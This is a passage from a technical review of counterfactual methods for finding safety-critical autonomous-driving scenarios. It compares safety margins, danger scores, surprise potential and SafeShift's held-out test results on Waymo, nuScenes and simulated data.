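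The recordings contain no crashes, so Laughter used simulation to check the predictions. The intelligent driver model (IDM), a standard formula for how drivers adjust their speed to the car ahead, controlled the follower. With the default settings, the follower kept such large gaps that it never hit the leader. Laughter therefore varied the settings from timid to aggressive and ran 4,200 tests in which the leader braked.

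The measure predicted contact in 16.5% of the tests, but contact occurred in 30.2%. Laughter attributes the gap to simulated followers that braked more gently than the assumed 6 m/s². The predicted and actual smallest gaps had a rank correlation of 0.59, so the measure ordered the tests moderately well even though it underestimated the overall contact rate by nearly half.

For gaps of 12 to 20 meters and a leader braking at 6 m/s², the actual contact rate rose from 22% to 60% as the follower's acceleration increased. Laughter calls this causal evidence, but the experiment controlled the leader's braking, not the follower's acceleration, which varied with how aggressive the driver was. Some of the increase could come from aggressive drivers also going faster or braking later.

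The study has one author, covers one road and has no crashes to compare against, so it supports using the measure to find candidates for review but not to estimate how dangerous they are. Someone who already computes headway could start with a simpler version by listing the following vehicles with short headways and putting those that are accelerating at the top.

### How far others would have to misbehave

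The 27 settings show how much can depend on a severity that someone fixes in advance. Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023), in *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness*, instead increase the severity until a collision happens. Their counterfactual safety margin is the smallest misbehavior by other road users that would have made the ego vehicle crash. If λ is the intensity of the misbehavior, then

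margin = the smallest λ between 0 and λmax at which the probability of a collision exceeds ε.

A small margin means that a minor mistake by someone else would have caused a collision. If even λmax causes no collision, the program records only that the margin is larger than λmax. The threshold ε prevents a single unlucky simulation from setting the margin. It has no effect when the simulation is deterministic, because the collision probability is then either 0 or 1.

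The same idea works for a late reaction by the ego vehicle. For a driver approaching a stationary queue, the longest delay that still avoids contact is G/v − v/(2b), where *b* is the hardest braking available. At 6 m/s², the car that starts braking 30 meters away at 10 m/s could brake at most 2.2 seconds later, a shorter delay than in case A or case B. The searcher then has to choose only a braking limit, not a delay, and can rank every scene by its longest safe delay.

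Zanardi and colleagues define five kinds of misbehavior.

| Misbehavior | What the other drivers do | Intensity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness | Drive more aggressively | A setting of the driver model | 0 to 1 |
| Distraction | Repeatedly look away, with half a second of attention in between | Length of each distraction | 0 to 5 s |
| Illegal precedence | Ignore a stop sign or red light | Probability of ignoring it | 0 to 1 |
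| Impaired reflexes | React to outdated information | Delay of the information | 0 to 1 s |
| Unseen | Don't notice the ego vehicle until it is close | 1 ÷ distance at which they notice it | 0 to 20 per meter |

Distraction, impaired reflexes and failure to see a vehicle change only what a simulated driver perceives, so a developer can add them to any driver model, including a neural network whose workings are unknown. As Zanardi and colleagues implemented them, aggressiveness and illegal precedence require changes to the model itself.

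The intensities have different units, so a margin of 0.5 for distraction can't be compared with a margin of 0.5 for illegal precedence. Equal steps on one scale may also not be equally serious. At an intensity of 1 per meter, other drivers notice the ego vehicle only from a meter away, and at 20 per meter only from 5 centimeters, so nearly all of the range up to 20 describes drivers who are effectively blind to it. Zanardi and colleagues suggest weighting each misbehavior by how often it happens, using insurance claims and the mistakes that automated vehicles observe on the road. This would make margins more comparable, but they leave the weighting to future work.

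Simulating a misbehavior also requires knowing how the ego vehicle would respond, but a regulator or insurer usually can't access the vehicle's software. Zanardi and colleagues therefore compute two bounds.

- For the **lower bound**, the ego vehicle repeats its recorded path whatever the others do. The true margin should be at least this large, provided that the vehicle's real reaction would have been better than none.
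- For the **upper bound**, the ego vehicle makes the best possible evasive maneuver, knowing what the others will do. The program looks for the path that minimizes the probability of a death, then of serious injury, then of moderate injury.

The lower bound takes little compute, and it treats the ego vehicle the same way re-scoring does when it alters another road user. A competent planner may therefore have easily handled a scene flagged that way. The upper bound is much harder to compute because the program has to search many possible maneuvers, with the other vehicles responding to each one.

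Zanardi and colleagues tested the method on scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing motion planners. On average over 100 episodes, stronger misbehavior caused more collisions, but in some episodes very strong misbehavior prevented a collision that weaker misbehavior caused. A program should therefore raise the intensity in small steps from zero, because a search that repeatedly halves the range could skip the lowest intensity that causes a crash.

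They then compared 100 episodes with average starting speeds above 12 m/s with 100 slower ones. The margins did not clearly differ between the two groups, but the collisions in the faster group were more severe. Ranking by margin alone would miss this difference in severity, so it makes sense to also record the likely injury or impact speed.

Finally, they compared a standard IDM driver with two impaired versions, one that received information 0.2 seconds late and one that could see only 10 meters. The impaired drivers mostly had smaller margins, as expected. But this is an easy test, since the impairments closely resemble the misbehaviors used to measure the margin. The episodes were also simulated. The experiments show that the method can detect a driver who is worse by design, but not that vehicles with smaller margins crash more often on real roads.

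### Which road user to alter

In these simulations, all the other drivers misbehave at once, so the margin doesn't identify whose good behavior had kept the scene safe. *CounterScene* looks for a single road user instead. Its danger score is meant to measure how much risk that road user's present behavior is suppressing. For paths that cross, the score is

relative speed ÷ (difference in arrival time + 0.5 s).

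The reasoning is that if two vehicles reach the same place at nearly the same time and at high relative speed, a small change in timing would cause a severe crash. When one vehicle follows another, the score is their relative speed divided by the sum of the smallest distance between them and 1 meter.

The program takes the arrival times from the recorded paths, so the longer a driver waits when yielding, the less danger their yielding appears to prevent. With a relative speed of 10 m/s, a driver who lets the ego vehicle pass and crosses one second later scores 6.7, while one who crosses four seconds later scores only 2.2. The program discards crossing conflicts whose arrival times differ by five seconds or more. The score therefore works best for narrow escapes, and someone looking for early, cautious behavior would do better to try altering every road user.

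The ranking also puts every eligible crossing conflict above every following conflict, regardless of score, so a slow encounter at a junction can outrank a fast car closing in from behind. As with TTC, two cars traveling in the same direction at the same steady speed score zero, however close they are.

Anyone reusing the score should also check how the program measures distance. The published formula uses the smallest distance between any point on one vehicle's path and any point on the other's, even if the vehicles were there at different times. If one car follows another 30 meters behind and both travel at 15 m/s, the follower reaches the leader's earlier position after two seconds, so this distance is close to zero even though the real gap stays at 30 meters. Comparing positions at the same instant would be better for following conflicts.

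*CounterScene* tests the selection step by changing only the rule its scenario generator uses to choose the road user. The test uses 100 scenes from nuScenes, with simulations of 3 and 7 seconds.

| How the road user was chosen | Collision rate | Average deviation from the recorded paths |
|---|---|---|
| Danger score | 11.0% | 0.72 m |
| At random | 10.0% | 1.02 m |
| By distance | 9.5% | 1.00 m |
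| By TTC | 8.0% | 1.04 m |

The differences in collision rate are too small to mean much. With 100 scenes and two durations, choosing by danger score produced only about two more collisions in 200 simulations than choosing at random. The difference in deviation is more convincing. Choosing by danger score kept traffic roughly 30% closer to what actually happened with about as many collisions, which suggests that it found road users whose behavior needed less change to cause one.

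Another way to judge a choice is by how many safe paths it leaves the ego vehicle. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing*, train a program to alter or add road users one at a time. They count how many of a fixed set of possible paths, such as going straight or changing lanes, remain free of collisions for the ego vehicle, rather than measuring TTC or distance. A car that blocks the neighboring lane may not change TTC, but it raises the risk by removing an escape route. Liu and colleagues also penalize scenes with no safe path, since no planner could avoid a crash in them.

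## Measuring how far other road users would change their behavior

The probes described so far alter a road user's motion and then check how close the scene comes to a collision. Another kind of counterfactual score instead measures how much editing one road user's motion changes a model's forecasts for everyone else. A program runs the forecasting model on the original and edited scenes and compares the results. A large difference means that the others' behavior depends heavily on what this road user does.

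Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) call this quantity surprise potential in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*. They compare it to potential energy because somebody could have been surprised if the edited road user had acted differently, even if nobody in the recording was.

The formula is

**S = D(F(scene), F(edited scene)).**

*F* is a forecasting model that predicts several possible paths for each road user and gives each path a probability and a spread. *D* is a distance between two such forecasts. The remaining choice is how to edit the scene.

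### Eight versions of a scene

Ding and colleagues compare eight versions, which differ in what the forecasting model receives about the edited road user.

| Version | Part changed | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | Everyone's recorded history, as in ordinary forecasting |
| Recorded future | Future | Also the path that the road user went on to take |
| Constant velocity | Future | A path at constant velocity |
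| Lane following | Future | A path along the nearest lane |
| Predicted future | Future | A path that another forecast considers likely |
| Future primitive | Future | A short maneuver from elsewhere in the dataset |
| Removal | History | The scene without this road user |
| History primitive | History | A short maneuver in place of what the road user just did |

A motion primitive is a recorded maneuver that lasts a few seconds, such as a left turn or a lane change. The program uses only primitives that stay on the road and hit nobody, so these edits represent ordinary driving.

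The formula compares the unedited scene with an edited version, but a program can compare any two versions. The best-performing score compares forecasts from different history primitives, so neither forecast uses what the ego vehicle actually did in the preceding seconds. The score therefore measures how much other road users' behavior varies across many things the ego vehicle might have been doing, not how far their behavior would depart from what happened.

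### The distance between two forecasts

Suppose another car is approaching a crossing. With the ego vehicle's original history, the model predicts a 70% chance that the car stops after 10 meters and a 30% chance that it drives on for 30 meters. With the edited history, the chances are 20% and 80%.

The Wasserstein distance measures the least movement of probability needed to turn one forecast into the other. Here, half of the probability has to move 20 meters. Ding and colleagues multiply the probability moved by the squared distance, so the result is 0.5 × 20² = 200 square meters. They also add a term for any change in a path's spread. Along a single line, this term is the squared difference between the two standard deviations, so a spread that grows from 1 to 3 meters adds 4 square meters to the squared distance for that path.

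The measure has no final square root, which gives large, unlikely changes a lot of weight. A 5% chance of a 20-meter change counts as much as a certain change of 4.5 meters. Taking the root would not change a ranking based on single comparisons, but it could change one based on averages over several edits.

They also tested two simpler distances, and the example shows what each one misses.

- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** measures how much the probabilities change but not how far apart the outcomes are. It is 0.58 in the example, and would still be 0.58 if the two outcomes were only 5 meters apart, provided that their spreads did not overlap. The Wasserstein cost would fall from 200 to 12.5 square meters.
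- **The L2 distance** pairs the likeliest path in one forecast with the likeliest in the other, then the second likeliest, and so on. If the chance of stopping drops from 90% to 55%, the order stays the same and the distance is zero. If it drops from 51% to 49%, the order flips and both pairs are suddenly 20 meters apart. The Wasserstein cost of this tiny change is only 8 square meters.

### The nuScenes study

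Ding and colleagues tested the scores on nuScenes, using segments with 5 seconds of history and 4 seconds of future. The project page for *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* lists 15,530 training segments and 3,319 validation segments, with positions every half second. It also provides scores for segments from Waymo and a small version of nuPlan, but the comparison with human judgment covers only nuScenes.

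People find it hard to put a number on how interactive a scene is, so five annotators each compared 1,000 pairs of scenes and picked the more interactive one in each pair. Comparing every pair in the validation set would have taken about 5.5 million judgments, so Ding and colleagues trained a reward model, a network that predicts such preferences, and used it to rank the whole set.

They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between this ranking and each score's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was consistently above 0.8 for scores that used history primitives on one side. It was below 0.3 for all the simple rules, including TTC, top speed, top acceleration, the smallest distance to another road user, and the number of road users within 5 meters.

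They also treated the scenes in the top tenth of the reward model's ranking as interactive. The best score ranked a random interactive scene above a random other scene 86% of the time. At that rate, only about half of the scenes in the score's own top tenth would be interactive by this definition, assuming the scores in both groups followed normal curves of equal width.

One of the weak rules was the error of an ordinary forecast, which suggests that the edit adds something beyond prediction error. Jaiswal (2026), in *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture*, also found only a small benefit from prediction error. Jaiswal trained a network on 1,322 short nuPlan clips to predict a compressed description of the next 2.5 seconds, then ranked the clips by its error. In finding clips with labels such as unprotected turns or nearby pedestrians,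 the ranking had an average precision of 0.512, compared with 0.436 for chance. But an untrained network with random weights reached 0.489, so training accounts for less than a third of the improvement over chance.

### Which parts of the score matter

The forecasting model and the distance matter more than the choice of the second edit. When one side uses history primitives, changing the version on the other side only moves the correlation between 0.804 and 0.827.

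| Version of the score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Best edit, Wasserstein distance, ten possible paths | 0.827 |
| One possible path instead of ten | 0.822 |
| KL divergence instead of Wasserstein distance | 0.791 |
| Diffusion model instead of a direct forecast | 0.722 |
| L2 distance instead of Wasserstein distance | 0.709 |
| One shared coordinate system for the whole scene | 0.703 |
| Diffusion model and shared coordinate system | 0.602 |

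The best model is query-centric and describes road users by their positions relative to each other. A scene-centric model describes all of them from one reference point and tends to be less accurate far from it. In this study, the diffusion model builds its forecast from 50 random samples, and Ding and colleagues attribute its lower correlation to the resulting noise.

They conclude from the weak L2 result that a score has to account for uncertainty. But the score with a single possible path, which leaves nothing to pair wrongly, performs almost as well as the one with ten, so much of the L2 score's problem may come from pairing the wrong paths. For someone with limited computing power, a single path and a good forecasting model look like a reasonable place to start.

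### Interactive does not mean dangerous

The annotators chose the more interactive scene rather than the more dangerous one, and a highly interactive scene can be safe. At a four-way stop where drivers take turns, for example, a small change in when the ego vehicle arrives alters who goes first, so the forecasts shift a lot even though nobody is at risk.

The reverse happens in case A, where a driver brakes for a stationary queue. The queued cars stay where they are whatever the ego vehicle has been doing, so their forecasts barely change and the surprise potential is close to zero. A search based on surprise potential would therefore miss almost all dangers like this one, which the driver removed by braking.

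It does better with close following at equal speed, where TTC is infinite, as long as the ego vehicle is in front. A driver close behind has to respond to almost anything the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle is following too closely, the driver ahead has little reason to react, and the score stays low.

The correlation of 0.827 also measures agreement with the reward model, not directly with people. The reward model and the scores both use a motion prediction framework, so they may respond to the same features of a scene for reasons unrelated to human judgment. Ding and colleagues found that the reward model's correlations leveled off after 30% of the pooled labels, so more labels of the same kind would change little. They do not report how often the reward model correctly predicts a new human choice, which would be more useful to know.

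Two further experiments relate surprise potential more directly to safety. Ding and colleagues divided the validation set into five equal bands by surprise potential and ran two planners on each band. One planner kept its lane and speed, and the other used a learned forecast to choose its path. For both planners, the average time-to-collision (TTC) fell as surprise potential rose.

This is some evidence that high-scoring scenes are riskier, but it relies on TTC, which has the weaknesses described earlier. The result is consistent with TTC's low correlation in the human comparison. Each band contains about 660 segments, so the averages can follow a clear trend even if TTC and surprise potential often differ on single scenes. The planner that keeps its lane and speed is essentially the constant-speed probe, so the experiment suggests that the two kinds of counterfactual score agree to some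 extent on average.

In the other experiment, Ding and colleagues trained planners on data that contained more copies of high-scoring segments. The sampling weight was

weight = exp(−rank ÷ (τ × number of segments)),

where rank 1 is the highest surprise potential and a smaller τ concentrates training on the top of the list. Planners generally improved on all four measures, which were average and final distance from the recorded path, collision rate and TTC, when τ was between 0.5 and 5. Below 0.5, they overfitted to a few difficult scenes.

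The top tenth of segments supplies about 21% of the training samples at τ = 0.5 but only 10.9% at τ = 5. Uniform sampling would give 10%, so any real benefit at τ = 5 should be small. The experiment varies only the strength of the weighting, so it doesn't show whether surprise potential selects better training data than other scores would, such as TTC or the number of nearby road users.

### Why an edited future can mislead

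The idea of scoring a shift in forecasts goes back to *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021), a study with Waymo. Conditional behavior prediction forecasts one driver's path given another driver's future path. Tolstaya and colleagues measure the KL divergence between this forecast and one made without the other driver's future path, then average it over the paths that driver is likely to take. The result is the mutual information between the two futures, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

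Suppose driver A is equally likely to go or wait. Driver B has a 90% chance of yielding if A goes and a 10% chance if A waits, so B's chance of yielding is 50% when A's choice is unknown. The KL divergence between B's behavior given A's choice and B's behavior without that knowledge is 0.37 nats for either choice, so their average, the mutual information, is also 0.37. If B yielded half the time whatever A did, the mutual information would be zero. Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't show who influences whom.

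Tolstaya and colleagues trained their model on 19 million scenarios from Waymo's own driving. Knowing another driver's future reduced the forecast error by about 10% on average, and by more for pairs with high mutual information. But their search also flagged two cars slowing side by side for the same traffic light. Each car's future helped predict the other's, though neither driver was reacting to the other. Because the forecast improves in this case too, checking for an improvement can't expose the mistake.

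Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, identify a more serious problem with feeding a future path to a model. In recorded traffic, drivers usually accelerate into a junction when the other car is already yielding. A model trained on such recordings learns to treat acceleration as a sign that the other driver will yield. If someone inserts an aggressive path, the model predicts that others will yield as though they had known the plan in advance.

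Tang and colleagues demonstrate this with two simulated cars, each 15 meters from the point where their paths meet. A human-driven car approaches at 8 m/s and a robot car at 5 m/s. The robot car then accelerates at 5 m/s² to 10 m/s. In the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When Tang and colleagues forced the robot car to follow the same path in simulation, the human driver sometimes didn't yield or braked much later than forecast, and some runs ended in a collision.

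This may help explain why edits to the history generally outperformed edits to the future in the nuScenes study. Other drivers could have seen a changed history, so the model doesn't have to treat them as if they knew the future. Ding and colleagues likewise suspect that information leaks from the future path. They describe changing the history as an intervention that cuts the link between the ego vehicle's behavior and its causes. However, the model still learned from ordinary recordings, so if the new history contains braking, it may treat the braking as a sign of a red light or an obstacle and predict that everyone else will slow down too.

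### Removing a road user

The simplest edit is to delete a road user and see whose forecast changes. To test their score, Tolstaya and colleagues kept only the few vehicles with the highest mutual information with the ego vehicle, deleted the rest, and forecast the ego vehicle's path again. This worked better than keeping the nearest vehicles when they kept up to four, but keeping the nearest worked better when they kept more.

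Recent studies apply deletion to models that drive from camera images. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes objects one at a time and ranks them by how far the model's planned path moves. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object named as relevant in the model's written reasoning, then checks whether the reasoning and the path both change. These experiments measure how objects influence the driving model, whereas surprise potential measures how the ego vehicle influences other road users.

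All these scores need forecasts that stay the same when nothing relevant changes. Ding and colleagues found that unstable forecasts caused most of their false positives. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) measured this instability with human labels. Five people watched each 20-second segment underlying Waymo's validation set and marked every road user who influenced the ego vehicle's driving. Roelofs and colleagues counted a road user as causal if at least one labeler marked them, to be confident that everyone else was irrelevant.

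On average, only 13% of road users were causal. Their average distance from the ego vehicle was 28 meters, compared with 49 meters for all road users. Cyclists were more likely to be causal than pedestrians or vehicles. The judgment is partly subjective, since 24% of the causal road users were chosen by only one labeler.

Deleting the non-causal road users changed the forecast error for the ego vehicle by 25 to 38%, depending on the model, although it should have left the forecast unchanged. The error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of six forecast paths.

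| Road users deleted | Average change in forecast error |
|---|---|
| All causal | 0.145 m |
| All non-causal | 0.131 m |
| As many non-causal as there are causal | 0.051 m |

When the same number of road users is deleted, the models respond more if those road users are relevant. But deleting irrelevant ones still produces a third of that response. Most scenes changed little, while a few changed by more than a meter and some by as much as 8 meters. A search that looks only at the highest scores would probably pick out these outliers. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that some models use other vehicles, even parked ones, instead of the map to locate the road.

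In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) argue that this overstates the problem. The labelers were told to mark only direct influences. In a queue of five cars, for example, they were to mark only the one nearest the ego vehicle, even though braking by the car at the front could eventually stop the ego vehicle. Road users can also matter as a group when none of them matters individually. If two pedestrians block a lane, the ego vehicle can proceed only when both are deleted.

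To measure true effects, Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of 8 to 18 pedestrians with and without particular individuals. Removing more than two supposedly non-causal neighbors together often changed a pedestrian's course. When a single non-causal neighbor was removed, the forecasting models were fairly stable, and their errors in estimating the effect were roughly a tenth as large as for causal neighbors. The models' bigger failure was underestimating real influence, especially when it passed through a third person. If the same is true of road traffic, surprise potential will miss some chain reactions and also raise false alarms.

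Crowded scenes seem especially difficult. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) trained models on ordinary Waymo scenes and tested them on the 15% with the most non-causal road users, after deleting those road users. For four models that use other traffic as input, the error in the final position was 21 to 27% higher than on ordinary scenes. It was also 12% higher for a simple model that uses only the ego vehicle's path, which the deletions can't affect. So a substantial part of the increase probably comes from the scenes themselves being harder.

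The crowded test set overlapped less with a test set of the same size chosen for safety relevance than two random selections did with each other (a Jaccard index of 0.01, compared with about 0.08). So if unstable forecasts are most common in crowded scenes, many false positives may come from scenes that a safety score would rank low.

A practitioner can use the labels to check a forecasting model before using it for surprise potential. The check is to delete one non-causal road user at a time from the labeled Waymo scenes and record how far the forecast for the ego vehicle moves. These shifts are mostly noise, so a score of similar size is poor evidence of an interaction. *What Do They See?* reduces the noise by comparing the average of many sampled paths before and after a deletion, because using only the closest path could make a lucky sample look like a real effect. The check covers only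 influence on the ego vehicle. Surprise potential measures the ego vehicle's influence on others, for which the Waymo data has no comparable labels.

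## Comparing the scenarios that each method flags

A developer who already ranks scenes with surrogate metrics needs to know which scenes counterfactual re-scoring would add to the list and which it would drop. Published comparisons show this only indirectly, mostly by measuring how often a forecasting model's predictions collide in the scenes a method selected. Comparing the lists directly takes more work but makes the differences clearer.

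### A procedure for comparing two lists

1. Cut the recordings into scenarios that don't overlap in time, as Navarro and colleagues did for their sample, so that one event can't fill several places on a list.
2. Score every scenario as recorded.
3. Score every scenario again with one trajectory replaced, using the same pairs of road users, metrics, weights and caps.
4. Take the same number of scenarios from the top of each list.
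5. Measure how much the two flagged sets overlap and how well the full rankings agree.
6. Sort the flagged scenarios into those on both lists, those that only the metrics flagged, and those that only the what-if flagged.
7. Draw a random sample from each group and have people review it without knowing which group a scene came from.

The third step is easy to get wrong. If the metrics cover all pairs but the probe covers only pairs that include the ego vehicle, the lists of flagged scenarios will differ even if the probe adds no information beyond the metrics.

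The two methods have to flag the same number of scenes because a longer list catches more scenes of every kind. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, consider it impractical to test every fragment of a large archive, so a developer usually has room for only a limited number of scenes anyway. Suppose the metrics flag 20% of a corpus and counterfactual re-scoring flags 70%. If the two lists were independent, their Jaccard index would be about 0.18. Even if the longer list contained every scene on the shorter one, the index would be only 0.29.

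With equal budgets, two unrelated lists that each hold a share *p* of the scenarios have an expected Jaccard index of about

p ÷ (2 − p).

If two methods each flag 5% of scenarios at random, their expected Jaccard index is about 0.03. It rises to 0.08 if they each flag 15% and 0.11 if they each flag 20%. It also helps to measure how much one method's selection changes when its settings change. If changing the metrics' weights by 20% already lowers the index between the old and new selections to 0.4, an index of 0.3 between the metrics and counterfactual re-scoring is unremarkable.

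The Spearman correlation compares the full rankings, but most of a corpus consists of uneventful scenes whose order doesn't matter. Ding and colleagues found that most nuScenes scenes were not interactive as measured by surprise potential. A moderate correlation can also hide large differences among the cases ranked most dangerous. Laughter's braking-leader score had a rank correlation of 0.54 with modified TTC, but only about a third of the cases in the most dangerous tenth by one measure were also in the most dangerous tenth by the other.

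The result also depends on which counterfactual score ranks the scenes. The table shows TTC, DRAC and headway for four scenes from earlier examples.

| Scene | Recorded score | Score at constant speed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss behind a slower car | 3.7 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Following at equal speed, half a second behind | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Case B (harder braking for a queue) | 1.71 | 6.0 | 4.29 |
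| Case A (gentle braking for a queue) | 1.09 | 6.0 | 4.91 |

If each method selects two scenes, ranking by recorded score selects the near miss and the close follower, while ranking by difference selects cases A and B. The Jaccard index is zero and the rank correlation is −0.8. Part of this disagreement arises because the difference is calculated by subtracting the recorded score, so a higher recorded score lowers the difference. SafeShift instead takes the higher of the recorded and altered scores, which biases the comparison towards agreement because both rankings then use the recorded score. The altered score alone is the fairest basis for measuring overlap, but here three scenes score 6.0, so a second measure, such as impact speed, is needed to break the tie.

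### What a review can establish

The overlap between the scenarios that two methods flag shows how far the methods differ, but not which one is right. Westhofen and colleagues distinguish the scenarios that are actually critical for an application from those that a metric indicates as critical. Two methods can flag nearly the same scenarios and both miss most of the actually critical ones, so somebody has to look at the scenes.

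If the two methods each flag 1,000 scenarios from a corpus of 20,000, and 400 scenarios appear on both lists, then 600 are unique to each list and the Jaccard index is 0.25.

| Group | Scenes | Share that reviewers find worth keeping | Scenes worth keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| Metrics only | 600 | 20% | 120 |
| What-if only | 600 | 30% | 180 |

The metrics' list then holds 360 useful scenes and the what-if list holds 420. Replacing the metrics' list with the what-if list would gain 180 useful scenes and lose 120, so a developer who can keep 1,600 scenes should merge the two.

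Small samples can't reliably show that one group has a larger share of useful scenes than another. If reviewers look at 50 scenes from a group in which 30% are useful, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Distinguishing 30% from 20% reliably takes about 300 scenes per group.

The 18,400 scenes on neither list are even harder to judge. If reviewers check 100 of them and find none useful, as many as 3% of the 18,400 could still be useful. That is about 550 scenes, slightly more than the number of useful scenes found on the two lists combined.

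The wording of the question put to reviewers can also decide which method looks better. Asking whether anyone came close to harm will favor the surrogate metrics, while asking whether a moment's inattention would have caused a crash will favor counterfactual re-scoring. It makes sense to ask both questions and report the answers separately. If reviewers find absolute ratings difficult, they can compare pairs of scenes instead, as the annotators in the surprise potential study did for interactivity.

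### What each group tends to contain

The following table lists what reviewers will probably find, based on how the two scores work. It assumes a constant-speed probe that alters one road user at a time.

| Group | Likely contents | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Late, hard braking behind a slower or stopped vehicle; crossing conflicts in which someone stopped just in time | Dense, slow traffic with small gaps; tracks that overlap because of measurement errors |
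| Metrics only | Close following at equal speed; drivers who accelerate into a narrow gap | Fast or abrupt driving with nobody nearby, if the score includes individual behavior |
| What-if only | Early braking for a hazard; followers whose leader brakes after the cut; road users who gave way in good time | Routine stops at red lights; pedestrians who waited at the curb; a car behind that would simply have waited |

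Scenes end up in the metrics-only group mainly because other scenes overtake them in the ranking. For example, the probe doesn't change the score of a driver who follows closely at a steady speed, but that scene drops off the list because hundreds of ordinary stops now rank above it.

The what-if-only group can be mixed, as two Waymo scenes that Navarro and colleagues use to illustrate their toolkit show. In one, the ego vehicle waits at a traffic light while other vehicles approach and stop behind it. In the other, the ego vehicle approaches an intersection as a cyclist begins to turn left across its path. A road user who failed to react could cause a collision in either scene, but most developers would want only the second. Where the map records traffic signal states, a searcher can count stops at red lights separately so that they don't use up the budget.

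### SafeShift's five held-out sets

Stoler and colleagues made the first direct comparison in 2023, using about 170,000 Waymo scenarios. For each of their five score variants, they held out the highest-scoring 20% of scenarios and trained MTR, a forecasting model, on scenarios from the remaining 80%. They then measured the model's collision rate, the average number of other road users that a forecast path hits when those users follow their recorded paths.

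| Score used to select scenes | Collision rate, validation | Collision rate, held out | Rise | Final position error, validation → held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.041 | 0.088 | 115% | 1.57 → 1.64 m |
| Extrapolated | 0.046 | 0.097 | 111% | 1.61 → 1.55 m |
| Combined | 0.048 | 0.098 | 104% | 1.60 → 1.59 m |
| Asymmetric | 0.044 | 0.099 | 125% | 1.61 → 1.58 m |
| **Asymmetric combined** | **0.044** | **0.100** | **127%** | **1.59 → 1.59 m** |

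The validation scenes come from the part of the corpus that was not held out based on the score. Stoler and colleagues conclude that counterfactual probing captured a fuller range of safety-relevant scenes.

The gain from the asymmetric combined score is smaller when measured relative to the validation rate. On the held-out scenes, this score led to 10.0 collisions per 100 forecast paths, 14% more than the 8.8 for the recorded score. But the validation rate was also higher, at 4.4 per 100 paths compared with 4.1. The held-out rate was 2.27 times the validation rate for the asymmetric combined score and 2.15 times for the recorded score, a difference of 6%.

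After the same adjustment, extrapolation and the symmetric combination rank below the recorded score. Both produced more collisions on held-out scenes than the recorded score did, but their validation rates rose even more. Either these scores left more difficult scenes in the other 80%, or the models trained on those scenes were slightly worse. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because each variant has its own model and its own test set. A cleaner test would train one model on a random sample and run it on all five flagged sets, leaving out any scenes it had trained on.

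Stoler and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the variation between training runs is unknown. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, a later benchmark study by Navarro and colleagues, roughly shows how much the choice of test scenes affects results. When they split Waymo scenes at random, the collision rates of five models differed between validation and test by −7.3% to +4.0%. For a smaller version of MTR, the difference was 3.3%. Their test sets were about a fifth the size of SafeShift's, so SafeShift's figures should vary less.

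By this standard, the 14% gain is probably real, while the 6% gain is less certain. All four what-if variants also fall between 0.097 and 0.100, well above the single recorded-score run at 0.088, but they differ too little from each other to show which is best.

### What the collision rate rewards

The result is partly circular because SafeShift's score counts collisions directly, as moments when two road users' center points or path segments overlap. A high-scoring set will therefore contain scenes in which even the recorded tracks overlap, and Stoler and colleagues found that recorded paths collided more than twice as often in the held-out set as in the validation set. Since actual crashes are so rare, many of these overlaps are probably measurement errors or very small gaps. Even a good model's forecasts for such scenes would often collide.

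All five variants use the same features, so the features don't explain why the asymmetric ones came out ahead. The asymmetric variants may have done better because they resemble the test more closely. Both the asymmetric score and the collision rate replace one road user's path and compare it with everyone else's recorded paths. The score's substitute path assumes constant speed, while the collision rate's is a forecast. A forecast that misses a driver's braking looks much like constant speed, so the asymmetric score tends to select scenes in which missing the braking leads to a predicted collision. Those scenes are useful for testing forecasting models, but a high collision rate on them is not independent evidence of danger.

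The position errors support this reading. The final error rose by 4.5% on scenes held out using the recorded score, but stayed the same or fell on scenes held out using each what-if variant. The what-if scores seem to select scenes where an ordinary error is enough to cause a collision, rather than scenes where motion is harder to predict.

Two other ways of splitting the data serve as controls. With a random split, results on validation and held-out scenes were similar. Stoler and colleagues also held out groups of scenes by road shape. Forecasts became slightly less accurate on those scenes, but the collision rate fell, so scenes that are unusual in some other way don't necessarily produce more collisions.

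SafeShift also reports that what-if scores have a much wider spread than recorded ones, and interprets this as a sign of greater variety. But its metrics have no upper limit, so some of the extra spread may come from extreme values at contact rather than from a wider range of situations.

The ablation doesn't measure how many scenes the five held-out sets share. The main ready-made configurations in Stoler and colleagues' repository cover the random split, the road-shape split and the asymmetric combined score, but not the recorded score. Measuring that overlap would probably require recomputing the recorded scores.

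### Why passing the probe is not enough

Navarro and colleagues ran their toolkit's constant-velocity prober on 5,000 scenarios from each of three datasets. The table shows how often the prober kept a change.

| Dataset | Ego vehicle altered | Another road user altered | Any change kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 34.4% | 36–40% | 70–74% |
| Argoverse 2 | 28.3% | 36–40% | 64–68% |
| nuPlan | 19.7% | 36–40% | 56–60% |

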